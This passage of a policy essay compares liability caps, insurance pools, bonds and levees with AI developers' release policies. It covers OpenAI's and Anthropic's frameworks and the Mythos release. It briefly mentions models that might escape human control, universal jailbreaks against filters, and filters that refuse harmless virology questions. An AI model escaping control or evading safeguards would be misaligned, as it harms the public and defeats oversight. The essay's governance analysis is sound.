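A liability cap higher than one developer could pay would need other sources of money, and the nuclear solution was to make the whole industry pay. Suppose five AI developers agreed to share equally any losses up to $200 billion. After a $400 billion disaster, each would owe $40 billion. A developer considering an early release would then face an expected cost of $0.4 billion, so it would go ahead for a gain of $0.8 billion, which would not have been enough without the pool. The pool would therefore make the developer less careful, even though the cap was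 twice what it could pay alone.

But each of the other four developers would also face an expected cost of $0.4 billion from that release, or $1.6 billion in total, so they would have a strong reason to inspect the developer and try to stop it. They would have a larger stake in one another's safety than most nuclear operators do, because each developer would pay a fifth of any loss, while the owner of a single reactor pays about a ninety-fifth. Charging riskier developers more, as Dubin and Rothwell recommended for reactors, would also restore some of the first developer's own incentive to be careful.

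### Whether AI has what kept nuclear plants careful

A developer's competitors could restrain it only if they could see what it was doing and had some power over it. INPO meets both conditions because its inspectors visit plants, an insurer requires companies to join, and a regulator that can close a plant may hear about any serious warning a company ignores. AI developers depend much less on insurance, since hardly anyone sells them cover for large disasters. The American government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, but it used export controls rather than a licence with known safety conditions.

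AI inspectors would also have less information to work with than nuclear inspectors. *Catastrophic Liability* acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear than those of a nuclear one. Nuclear engineers can study how a particular pump or valve might fail, while experts still disagree about which AI safeguards work best.

The nuclear industry was not especially small when INPO began. Davis and Wolfram report in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* that most companies owned only one or two reactors for the industry's first four decades, and that regulators set what they could charge. Companies could therefore teach each other how to prevent accidents without losing customers. The three largest companies now control more than a third of American nuclear capacity, and many plants compete to sell electricity. INPO survived this change, so competition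 need not prevent firms from cooperating on safety.

There are fewer AI developers than nuclear operators, which should make it easier for them to monitor one another, but a developer that learned how a rival had made its model safer might also learn how to make its own more capable. Some of American developers' strongest competitors are in China, where an American insurance pool could not make them pay or let its inspectors in. Published weights are a further problem for a system that makes the developer alone responsible, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards after it has been inspected, whereas a nuclear operator controls its reactor for as long as it runs.

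## Evidence from pollution, oil wells, fuel tanks, medicine and levees

Some hazardous activities, unlike nuclear power, allow a comparison between protected and unprotected operators. Courts and legislatures have limited the liability of some firms but not others, or required firms in one state to buy insurance but not firms in neighbouring states. Governments have also built flood defences in some places and not in others.

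### Parent companies and toxic waste

A large company often owns its factories through subsidiaries. If cleaning up a factory's waste costs more than the subsidiary is worth, the subsidiary can go bankrupt, and courts must decide whether the parent company owes the rest. Under the American Superfund law of 1980, their decisions used to depend on the factory's location. In seven of the eleven federal court circuits, judges made parent companies pay if they controlled the subsidiary or, in some places, merely had the power to control it. Elsewhere, parent companies paid only if they had abused the corporate form, for example through fraud.

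In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests for parent companies' liability and held that a parent was liable only if it had abused the corporate form or run the factory itself. The average Superfund clean-up cost $43 million.

Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared factories whose parent companies gained protection through the ruling with factories whose parents already had it. Their data covered almost 7,000 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. They compared each factory with others that had the same parent and others that used the same chemicals, so that one company's troubles or one chemical's decline would not distort the result.

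Over the next five years, toxic releases to the ground, the kind Superfund mainly targets, rose by 5 to 9 percent at the newly protected factories relative to the others. The rise was about 17 percent at factories whose parent was publicly traded. Factories with no parent company, which the ruling did not affect, showed no increase.

The protected factories became about 16 percent less likely to improve their production processes in ways that cut pollution, such as modifying equipment. Their output and employment hardly changed, so extra production doesn't explain the extra waste. The effects were strongest at subsidiaries that were slow to pay their bills. That fits the theory, since a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary can't pay for its own clean-up. Subsidiaries also became more likely to have credit scores that indicate a high risk of late payment. Protecting parents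 may therefore have produced more subsidiaries that could not have paid for a disaster.

The rise in emissions is less certain than it looks. Nearly 85 percent of the records show no ground releases. Zero has no logarithm, so Akey and Appel added one pound to every figure before taking logs. On that scale, a rise from nothing to 1 pound counts as much as a rise from 999 pounds to 1,999. The "5 to 9 percent" is the change in the logged figure divided by that figure's average of 0.90, not a percentage change in pounds.

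Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, reran one of the main estimates on the same data with Poisson regression, which can handle zeros without adding anything to them. The estimated effect went from 0.047 to −0.050, which would mean that emissions fell by about 5 percent. But the standard error was 0.138, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about a quarter. Nobody can therefore say with confidence whether the ruling raised total waste, though the new estimate doesn't refute the old one.

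Poisson regression may not be the right method either. Capponi and Qu (2025), in *Handling Sparse Non-negative Data in Finance*, show that it can perform badly when data contain many zeros and vary much more in some groups than in others. On several financial datasets, their recommended methods cut prediction errors by 50 to 90 percent compared with Poisson regression.

This dispute mostly does not affect the finding about pollution control, because Akey and Appel recorded only whether a factory had taken a given kind of measure. Factories had improved their processes in about 5 percent of the records, and the ruling lowered that share by a little under one percentage point. This is the better evidence that protecting parent companies made factories less careful. An AI developer could in principle seek the same protection by releasing its riskiest models through a subsidiary with few assets.

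### Doctors who are harder to sue

Caps on medical malpractice damages are closer to the liability limits that legislators have proposed for AI. Many American states limit what a jury can award an injured patient for pain and suffering, though not for lost earnings or medical bills. In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black studied five states that adopted such caps between 2003 and 2005. They used hospital records to count injuries that good care should mostly prevent, such as infections after surgery. These injuries became more common in the five states relative to states that had not adopted caps.

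The evidence is limited because it relies on five states that adopted caps within three years of each other, and on hospital staff's decisions about which injuries to record. The result is slightly surprising, because insurers pay most malpractice damages and usually charge doctors with bad records little more than those with good ones. If the caps did make doctors and hospitals less careful, it may be because they made lawsuits rarer. Lawsuits take up doctors' time and harm their reputations even when insurers pay the damages. Hospitals, which often pay claims themselves, would have had less reason to spend money on safety.

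The American military is a more extreme case, because for decades service members could not sue over negligent treatment in military hospitals. Their spouses and children could sue over treatment there, and service members could sue over treatment in civilian hospitals. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber compared these groups in *Defensive Medicine*. They also used the closure of hospitals on military bases, which moved patients into civilian care for reasons unrelated to their health. They estimated that immunity reduced spending on hospital stays by 5 percent and found no measurable harm to patients.

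They explain this as defensive medicine, in which doctors who fear lawsuits order some tests and treatments mainly to protect themselves. When that fear goes away, some of this spending stops, with little harm to patients. AI developers may take similar defensive precautions, such as filters that refuse harmless questions about virology, and a limit on liability could lead them to drop some of these.

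The two medical studies conflict less than they seem to. Soldiers could not sue their military doctors, but their families could, so the doctors may have kept the same careful habits with everyone. The doctors also answered to military superiors. And service members are mostly young and healthy, so a small rise in serious injuries would be hard to detect. The military result is good evidence that some of the care liability produces is wasteful, but weaker evidence that a hospital or an AI developer would stay safe without liability if nothing else kept it careful.

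### Fuel tanks and the price of insurance

Insurance for underground fuel tanks provides evidence that the bank studies don't, because one state switched from a flat price to risk-based prices.

Most of these tanks belong to petrol stations. Before 1990, nearly all of them were single-walled bare steel, which rusts, and leaking fuel can poison drinking water. Many stations are small businesses that a serious leak could bankrupt, so in 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency required owners to show that they could pay for leaks, normally through insurance or a state fund that covered at least $1 million per leak.

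Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds. Owners in such funds typically paid about $100 per tank each year, however old or rusty the tank was, and a tax of about one cent per gallon of fuel covered most of the remaining costs. By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund, while Michigan closed its own. Station owners in Michigan then had to turn to private insurers, which charged more for tanks that were likely to leak.

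*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) followed individual stations over fourteen years. After Michigan ended its fund, the share of tanks that leaked fell by more than 20 percent relative to neighbouring states that kept theirs. This avoided more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved around $400 million, at an average clean-up cost of $125,000. The saving came largely from owners who closed or replaced leak-prone tanks before they failed.

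Suppose an old steel tank has a 2 percent chance of leaking each year, and a leak costs $125,000. The expected cost is $2,500 a year, and a new double-walled tank would avoid nearly all of it. Under the state fund, an owner who replaces the tank still pays $100. A private insurer that knows the odds could lower the premium by almost $2,500, which would give the owner a financial reason to replace the tank.

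This comparison isolates the effect of insurance better than most studies do. Taxpayers covered most of the cost of the state funds, so almost every station owner joined where one existed, and careful owners did not opt out as the safer Kansas banks had. The federal rules on tank equipment were also the same on both sides of the state line. When Michigan closed its fund, it expected leaks to be a bigger problem there than in neighbouring states, so it is unlikely that they were about to fall anyway.

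Still, only one state made the switch, and something else could have changed in Michigan at the same time. Privately insured owners may also have hidden more leaks, since a claim could raise their premiums. The penalty for failing to report a suspected leak was $11,000 a day, but some owners might have risked it for a small leak.

The study also compares two kinds of insurance, because owners in the neighbouring states were insured too. In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) consider whether firms should have to carry insurance at all. They argue that small firms can escape fines by going bankrupt, and that regulators lack the staff to check whether every station follows the safety rules. Checking that a station has an insurance policy is much easier. They conclude that insurance lowered toxic releases from the tanks.

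These insurers had advantages that an AI insurer would lack. They could find out how old a tank was and what it was made of, and engineers knew how much a fibreglass or double-walled tank reduced the danger. They also had many accidents to learn from, with about 12,000 new leaks a year across the United States as late as 2006.

### Texas oil producers who had to post bonds

Oil and gas producers have to plug their wells when they finish with them, because an open well can contaminate groundwater. If a producer goes bankrupt first, the job is left to the state. In 2001, Texas passed a law requiring producers to obtain a bond or similar financial backing. With a bond, an insurer promises to pay the state, up to a fixed amount, if the producer fails to clean up.

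The insurers based their prices on a producer's finances and safety record. The law therefore changed little for large companies, which could already pay for the damage they did, but it made small and careless ones pay for a risk they had been leaving to the public. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used Texas's administrative records to see how each group responded. The rule took effect for each firm when it renewed its licence, and Boomhower reports in the online appendix no sign that firms shifted their renewal dates to delay it.

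Small producers' environmental records improved substantially. The American Economic Association's summary of the study describes a noticeable drop in their violations of water-protection rules and no meaningful change among large producers. Part of the improvement came because the producers with the worst records left the industry. Many other small firms cut production. In an early draft of his article, Boomhower estimated that about 6 percent of producers left immediately and that oil output fell by an average of about 5 percent among the smallest four-fifths of firms.

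The bond requirement reduced pollution partly by changing who drilled, since larger firms with better records took over most of the lost production. Some expensive production stopped altogether, and Boomhower thinks it may have been doing more harm than good.

The main doubt is how much each of these changes contributed. Violations among small producers could fall because the typical firm became more careful or because careless firms left the industry. Large and small producers also differ in ways other than their ability to pay, and a change in oil prices might have affected them differently. Not every exit helps the public, either. An insurer may charge a small firm with safe wells a high price for a bond because the firm has few assets, and that could drive it out too.

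Bonds also have to be large enough. According to ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death*, bonds in the 15 states that produce nearly all American oil and gas cover less than 2 percent of the projected cost of cleaning up their wells. If a producer with no other assets had posted a $20,000 bond for a $1 million clean-up, the state would have to pay the remaining $980,000.

Producers can also pass on the duty to plug a well by selling it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-revenue wells are sold especially often, and tend to go to lower-revenue firms. The new owners produce about as much from these wells but are less likely to plug them. Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* reports that by April 2026 Texas had more than 12,000 abandoned wells with no known or solvent owner, 37 percent more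 than a year earlier. A fixed bond can therefore become inadequate as wells age and pass to financially weaker firms. The increase doesn't show that the 2001 law failed, since there might have been more such wells without it.

### Levees and building on flood plains

The protections described so far change who pays for harm. A levee, an embankment that keeps a river off nearby land, prevents the harm itself until the water rises too high or the embankment breaks. Levees are therefore the closest of the five cases to hardened software or defences against biological weapons.

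The geographer Gilbert White warned in the 1940s that flood defences would encourage Americans to build on land that floods. Researchers now call this the levee effect. Levees stop small floods, so people build houses and factories behind them, and the rare flood that gets past a levee destroys far more than it would have before. A 2023 study of American levees by Meng Ding and colleagues, *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management*, supports the first part of this account, that levees encourage building. Urban growth on flood plains sped up after levees were built, and by more than it did in the surrounding counties.

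After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, Congress authorised larger defences. The planning scholar Raymond Burby reports that the Army Corps of Engineers expected 79 percent of the benefits to come from new development that the protection would make possible, and the rest from protecting what was already there. Developers did build on some of the land where the Corps expected new development. The defences failed during Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and most of the city flooded.

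The engineers' main reason for the project was the extra building it would allow, much as some advocates of AI resilience hope that defences will let people use more powerful models. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much people build. Suppose a flood plain holds $100 million of buildings and has a 5 percent chance each year of a flood that destroys them all. The table shows what happens if a levee cuts that chance to 0.5 percent.

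| | Value of buildings | Expected loss per year | Loss if a flood gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | $100 million | $5 million | $100 million |
| Levee, no new building | $100 million | $0.5 million | $100 million |
| Levee, five times the buildings | $500 million | $2.5 million | $500 million |
| Levee, fifteen times the buildings | $1.5 billion | $7.5 million | $1.5 billion |

With five times the buildings, the levee still halves the average loss, and people also gain the use of the land. The average loss rises only if the value of the buildings grows more than tenfold. But the worst flood now does five times the damage, so a society that especially wants to avoid the largest disasters might regret a defence even though it lowered average losses.

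It is hard to tell how much development levees cause, because governments tend to put them where they expect a town to grow, and some of that growth would have happened anyway. Insurance rules can also encourage building behind levees. American homeowners with federally backed mortgages normally have to insure a house in a high-risk flood zone, but an approved levee can take the house out of the zone. Some of the building may therefore be a response to cheaper ownership, and the owners are less likely to be insured when a levee fails.

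Relying on defences could be more dangerous with AI than with levees. Building houses behind a levee puts more property at risk but doesn't make the flood bigger, whereas a developer that relied on society's defences might release a more dangerous model. AI defences also face attackers who search for gaps. And a flood plain takes decades to build up, while a developer can remove a filter in a day. However, people who build behind a levee rely on it for their own safety and may not know how strong it is, while a developer has experts who could test society's defences before relying on them.

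### Comparing the five cases

The table sets the results side by side, with the two medical studies in separate rows.

| What changed | What happened to harm or care | Where the effect fell |
|---|---|---|
| A ruling shielded parent companies | Less pollution control; effect on total emissions uncertain | Care, with output unchanged |
| States capped malpractice damages | More preventable injuries in hospitals | Probably care |
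| Military doctors had immunity | 5 percent less hospital spending, no measured harm | Care, some of it wasteful |
| Michigan replaced a flat-rate fund with private insurance | Over 20 percent fewer tank leaks | Care, through closing or replacing tanks |
| Texas required bonds | Fewer violations by small producers | Both care and which firms stayed |
| Governments built levees | Fewer floods, but more property at risk | The amount of building |

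Limits on liability probably reduced care at factories and in civilian hospitals, though neither finding is firmly established. The military study suggests that less care does not always mean more harm. Factories are the more useful comparison for AI because their waste, like a misused model, mostly hurts people who never dealt with the company. The measured response among factories was modest, and most changed little, perhaps because other environmental rules still applied to them.

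The evidence that risk-priced cover raises care is stronger, mainly because of the results from Michigan. Those results also count against the common objection that insurance itself makes people careless. Station owners had full cover before and after the change, so if cover alone made them careless, leaks should not have fallen. The problem was that the earlier price did not reflect the tank's risk. The Texas results also support risk pricing, though producers there went from little or no cover to some, and the bonds were small.

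The cases differ most in whether firms changed their behaviour or left. Akey and Appel found that the same factories produced as much as before but did less to control pollution, so a regulator who watched only output would have missed the change. In Texas, some of the improvement came from a change in which firms were operating, which a regulator who only counted violations would have missed. For AI, this suggests tracking both what each developer spends on safety and which developers remain.

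Companies leaving the market would also have a different effect in AI. In Texas, their exit moved production to larger firms that had better records and could pay for the damage they caused. A requirement to carry cover would likewise favour the richest AI developers, but they might not be the most careful. If the price of cover depended mainly on a developer's ability to pay, a small, cautious company could leave the market while a large, reckless one stayed.

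## Whether AI developers count outside protection when they release models

Several AI developers publish rules for deciding when a model is safe enough to release, and some have explained particular releases. These rules and explanations provide some direct evidence of what developers would do, while the evidence from factories, petrol stations and flood plains is only suggestive.

### Which dangers OpenAI tracks

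OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which dangers the company tests for and what it must do before releasing a dangerous model. It covers only severe harm, which for OpenAI means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant AI ability and describe a plausible way for it to cause the harm. The harm must be severe, and people must not have been able to cause it with older tools, such as those of 2021. Finally, it must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or that nobody can feasibly repair it.

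Under this last test, OpenAI no longer has to track a harm that builds up slowly if society learns to repair it. But a harm that people feel at once still has to be tracked, however well society can repair it. An attack that shuts down hospitals does immediate damage, so better repair would not take hacking off the list. The test also doesn't distinguish between repairing harm and compensating people for it. Someone could argue that a large compensation fund makes a slow economic loss remediable, although OpenAI doesn't make that argument.

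In the same document, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, such as using a model to manipulate voters. OpenAI said that it did not meet its criteria and that many of the problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". The company still banned political manipulation, watched for it, and supported state bills on tracing AI-generated content, but it left part of the work to protections that society had not yet built.

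OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, lists harmful manipulation among the risks the company manages. OpenAI admits there that it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess them. These laws may have led OpenAI to take back responsibility for a danger it had largely left to society.

OpenAI sets a High and a Critical threshold for each danger it tracks. It requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches High, and even during development for one that reaches Critical. In biology, a model is Critical if it could help an expert create a new threat comparable to the most dangerous known agents. OpenAI says this could kill millions of people, "with few available societal safeguards". If a model reaches this threshold, OpenAI's rule is to halt development until it has specified good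 enough safeguards, and to help improve pandemic preparedness. The lack of outside protection is therefore one of OpenAI's reasons for its strictest rule. Better vaccines would weaken that reason but would not change whether a model had reached the threshold, which depends on what the model can help someone make.

The threshold for hacking is different because it depends on how well other people's systems are defended. A model can count as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. If the owners of those systems patch them well enough, the same model might no longer be able to break in, and would fall below the threshold. Better defences could therefore loosen OpenAI's release rule without anyone deciding to change it. That would be reasonable if OpenAI tested the model on typical systems, but if it used unusually well-defended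 ones, it would be assuming protection that most hospitals don't have.

### How OpenAI judges its safeguards

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI says a model could be shown to be safe from misuse by arguing, for example, that it refuses harmful requests, that monitoring catches criminals in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. None of these examples relies on protections outside the company, such as hospitals patching their software or vaccines being stockpiled.

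But the group also considers the risk other companies' models already pose. A separate section on marginal risk allows OpenAI to require weaker safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

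Those conditions apply when OpenAI changes the level of safeguards it requires. OpenAI also considers competitors' models in its ordinary assessment of whether safeguards are sufficient, but it doesn't repeat the conditions there. A competitor's carelessness could therefore influence a release without OpenAI announcing an exception.

OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Eleven days later, it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards successful behaviour, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls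 AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

Here OpenAI seems to have relied on its own controls. In August it announced changes including tighter isolation of models during research and closer monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, likewise describes aligning, isolating, blocking and monitoring models, all of which the company does itself. But OpenAI was rewriting its rules as a model crossed the threshold, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether its standard changed.

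### Rules that depend on competitors

Developers other than OpenAI also have safeguards that can depend on their competitors. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), written for GovAI, a British research organisation, reviewed developers' published safety rules. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published such rules, and at least six referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

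Amazon asked whether a model gave attackers more help than publicly available research and tools, a vague category that might include other models. Google DeepMind said it might protect a model's weights less strictly if publicly available models were just as capable and less secure. OpenAI and Anthropic said outright that they might lower their safeguards.

Meta considered a model critical only if a specified attack "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, this means that if two companies each had a model that could enable the attack, neither model would be critical, because the attack could occur with the other. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the test.

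Microsoft came closest to counting society's defences. Its risk assessment included "societal and institutional factors" that affect whether and how a danger causes harm. Under this rule, good hospital security could lower the risk Microsoft assigned to a model, though the rule doesn't specify by how much.

These provisions have grown over time. In 2023, Anthropic would have loosened its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting the government. By October 2024, it could do so if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and was creating a serious risk for the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act. OpenAI's first framework had no such provision. Google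 DeepMind moved partly the other way in September 2025, when it removed a line that made its adoption of safety measures depend on whether others adopted them.

The provisions concern careless competitors rather than safety nets, but they show that developers are willing to let their own caution depend on conditions outside the company. A developer that lowers its safeguards because its model adds little to the existing danger could use the same reasoning once defences had made its model less harmful. The reasoning might be sound in that case, because total harm would have fallen, whereas a careless competitor increases it.

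### Why matching a competitor could increase total risk

The case for matching a competitor depends on criminals using the least protected model anyway. Williams and colleagues doubt they will. Criminals may not know that another model would help them more, or may find it hard to switch, especially to a downloadable model they have to run themselves.

Suppose 1,000 criminals want help with an attack. Of these, 900 use a popular model whose safeguards stop 99 percent of them, and 100 use a competitor's model that stops half, so 59 criminals get help. If the popular model's developer weakens its safeguards to stop only 60 percent, the model is still more protective than the competitor's, but 410 criminals get help. The change would do no harm if all 1,000 had already moved to the competitor's model, because 500 would get help either way.

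Some criminals could also combine two models with different strengths. Other dangers increase with the number of people exposed. If a chatbot gives harmful medical advice, a second chatbot that does the same will hurt people who never used the first. The argument is weaker still for models that might escape human control. If one such model has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, a second could roughly double the risk.

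A developer would also have to know how capable a competitor's model was and how well its safeguards worked, but companies keep some of this information secret. They even struggle to assess their own models. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. The following February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. A developer under commercial pressure may overrate its own safeguards and underrate a competitor's.

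Even accurate comparisons could lower standards. One careless company could prompt all the others to weaken their safeguards at once, or small increases in risk could add up, as Bengio and colleagues also warn. Williams and colleagues point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures by arguing that a competitor had killed more passengers.

The reasoning might also fail in court. Williams and colleagues compare AI developers to several asbestos mines that exposed the same worker to dust, when the dust from any two of them was enough to cause a fatal disease. Each mine could argue that the worker would have become ill without it, but some courts would hold all of them liable. A developer that had recognised a danger, introduced safeguards and later weakened them would also struggle to claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

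### Anthropic's rules since 2026

Anthropic has since made more of its policy depend on other companies. It had previously committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to the stricter industry standard alone. It argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

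Competitors can also make Anthropic more cautious. Anthropic will match or exceed their protection if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a model able to automate or dramatically speed up AI research can show that catastrophic risk is contained. In that case, it will delay its own models until it can match them. If it has a clear lead, it will also delay until it can make a strong case for safety. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the safety goals Anthropic publishes alongside these rules are not hard commitments.

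Anthropic's rules include outside defences for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic plans to apply its existing protections to more uses of the model, identify the most worrying ways to make such weapons, and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to them. Its recommendation for the industry is stricter and would probably require safeguards that even a well-funded group could not reliably get around. Anthropic says it expects to meet its industry standard for simpler weapons, but it does not say this about new ones. Its own plan, which includes help with outside detection, therefore falls short of what it recommends for everyone, though Anthropic does not say that better detection excuses the gap.

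### What Anthropic waited for

Anthropic's release of its Mythos models shows how one developer behaved when it had both a dangerous model and a programme to strengthen society's defences. Mythos is the best-known recent case of a developer holding back a model, and the concern was its hacking ability. Anthropic had published thresholds for weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not for hacking.

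When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said it hoped eventually to give all its users models of that class. To do so, it needed safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs", which it planned to try first on a less dangerous model. It did not make wider release depend on how much of the world's software had been fixed. It gave the model to defenders through Project Glasswing because it expected similar abilities to spread soon, and it warned that defending the world's computer systems "might take years".

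On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join, many in industries such as power, water and healthcare. The company repeated its condition for general release and said that it had not yet developed the necessary safeguards and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, describing its safeguards as "robust enough for a general release". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

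Anthropic supported this judgement with evidence about the model. Outsiders who were offered a reward had spent more than 1,000 hours trying to defeat the filters, and none had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that works against the safeguards in general. Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic had also made the filters strict so that it could release the model sooner, accepting that they would block some harmless requests. Its stated reasons for the release did not include the flaws that Glasswing partners had patched.

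The timing supports this account, because a company waiting for software flaws to be fixed would have released the model later. Fable 5 came out nine weeks after Anthropic warned that the defensive work might take years. In late May, open-source maintainers had still not patched most of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

It is harder to explain how safeguards that did not exist on 2 June were robust enough on 9 June. Anthropic may have finished its tests that week, or the earlier announcement may already have been out of date. Anthropic may also have settled for less than the "highly robust" safeguards it had described. If it lowered its standard, competition is at least as likely a reason as patched software. In the 2 June announcement, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and said it was working as quickly as it could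 towards a general release.

Anthropic later put more emphasis on the time it had given defenders. In August, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described Glasswing as "a window of time" to fix flaws before similar models became widely available, much like Toner's adaptation buffer. This is consistent with the April condition, because a delay can help defenders even if something else determines when it ends. But someone who read only the August account might think Anthropic had waited until the flaws were fixed.

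Since June, Anthropic has relaxed its restrictions mainly for people it has vetted, or for uses in which customers can't control the model directly. In August, it let business customers run Mythos 5 scans of their own software. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but can't ask the model to build an attack. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access, and it blocks fewer requests from security professionals who qualify.

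Besides relaxing the restrictions for hacking, Anthropic planned vetted access for biologists, which it announced in June along with Fable 5. Patched software doesn't explain relaxing them for biology, where Glasswing had done nothing to improve defences. This suggests Anthropic was relying more on its knowledge of the users than on the strength of society's defences.

### Telling caution from risk compensation

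A developer is being cautious if it could safely release a model now but waits for defenders to patch their systems. If it lowers its own standard because the patches exist, it is engaging in risk compensation, though outsiders may not be able to tell the difference.

Suppose a model would cause an expected $4 billion of harm if released without filters, and its developer won't release it if the expected harm is more than $1 billion. Patches would prevent a quarter of the harm that gets past the filters. The table shows the expected harm, in billions of dollars, for three developers that all release after the patches are in place.

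| What the developer does | Harm if nobody had patched | Harm with patches | Type of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has filters that stop 80 percent of harm, but waits for patches | 0.8 | 0.6 | Caution |
| Has filters that stop only 70 percent, so can't release without patches | 0, because it doesn't release | 0.9 | Risk compensation |
| Has filters that stop 80 percent, but weakens them to 70 percent once patches exist | 0.8 | 0.9 | Risk compensation |

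In each case, the public sees a developer hold back a model, defenders patch their systems, and the developer release the model with filters. All three developers stay within their limit. The second developer's release may still be good for society if the model's benefits are worth more than $0.9 billion. The third developer's weaker filters add more risk than the patches removed, so society is worse off unless those filters have another benefit, such as blocking fewer students and researchers.

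To tell these developers apart, an outsider would need to know what each would have done without the patches. The best evidence would be a release condition the developer wrote down before the patches existed. Anthropic's April statement was such a condition, which makes it more informative than later explanations. But Anthropic did not say how robust the safeguards had to be, so nobody can use the statement to check whether the June safeguards met the original standard.

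A fuller record would include the developer's estimates of the remaining harm with and without outside defences, the safeguards it considered and rejected, and the date and reason for every change to a threshold. An outsider could use the two estimates to see whether the patches had made the difference between holding a model back and releasing it. Without the list of rejected safeguards, the third developer's weaker filters might look like the best it could do.

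Developers already keep parts of this record. OpenAI says it documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions in which that reasoning might fail. If it were relying on hospitals to patch their software, slow patching should be one of those conditions. Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, which must describe its safeguards and any notable changes to them. If it justifies going ahead partly by comparison with its competitors, it must explain how the comparison affected its assessment. If the comparison plays a major role, Anthropic's board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report. Anthropic has no similar requirement for decisions that rely on society's defences.

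How developers respond when defences fail would also help show whether they rely on them. A developer that sincerely relied on patched software would tighten its filters when it learned that the patches were late or faulty, as it might have during the rush of critical software flaws in October 2026. If a developer loosened its filters whenever defences improved but never tightened them when defences failed, it would probably be using the defences as an excuse for releases it wanted to make anyway.

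## Terms that would keep developers cautious

A safety net can pay victims without reducing what the developer owes. For example, a public fund could compensate everyone hurt in an AI disaster within weeks, without waiting for a court, and then sue the developer for the money. The developer would still expect to lose what the victims' lawsuits would have cost it.

For example, the developer with $100 billion in assets would earn $0.8 billion by releasing its model early, but doing so would add a 1 percent chance of $400 billion in harm. The table assumes that a court would hold the developer liable, and gives amounts in billions of dollars.

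| After the disaster | Victims receive | Developer pays | Taxpayers pay | Developer's expected cost | Its decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits only | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1 | Waits |
| Fund pays, then recovers all it can | 400 | 100 | 300 | 1 | Waits |
| Fund pays, then settles for half of that | 400 | 50 | 350 | 0.5 | Releases |
| Fund pays and recovers nothing | 400 | 0 | 400 | 0 | Releases |

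Victims do equally well under all three versions of the fund, but the developer stays cautious only if the fund recovers everything it can from the developer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers compensation funds financed by a flat tax reasonable only alongside strict regulation. A fund that also pursued the firm at fault would keep that firm more cautious.

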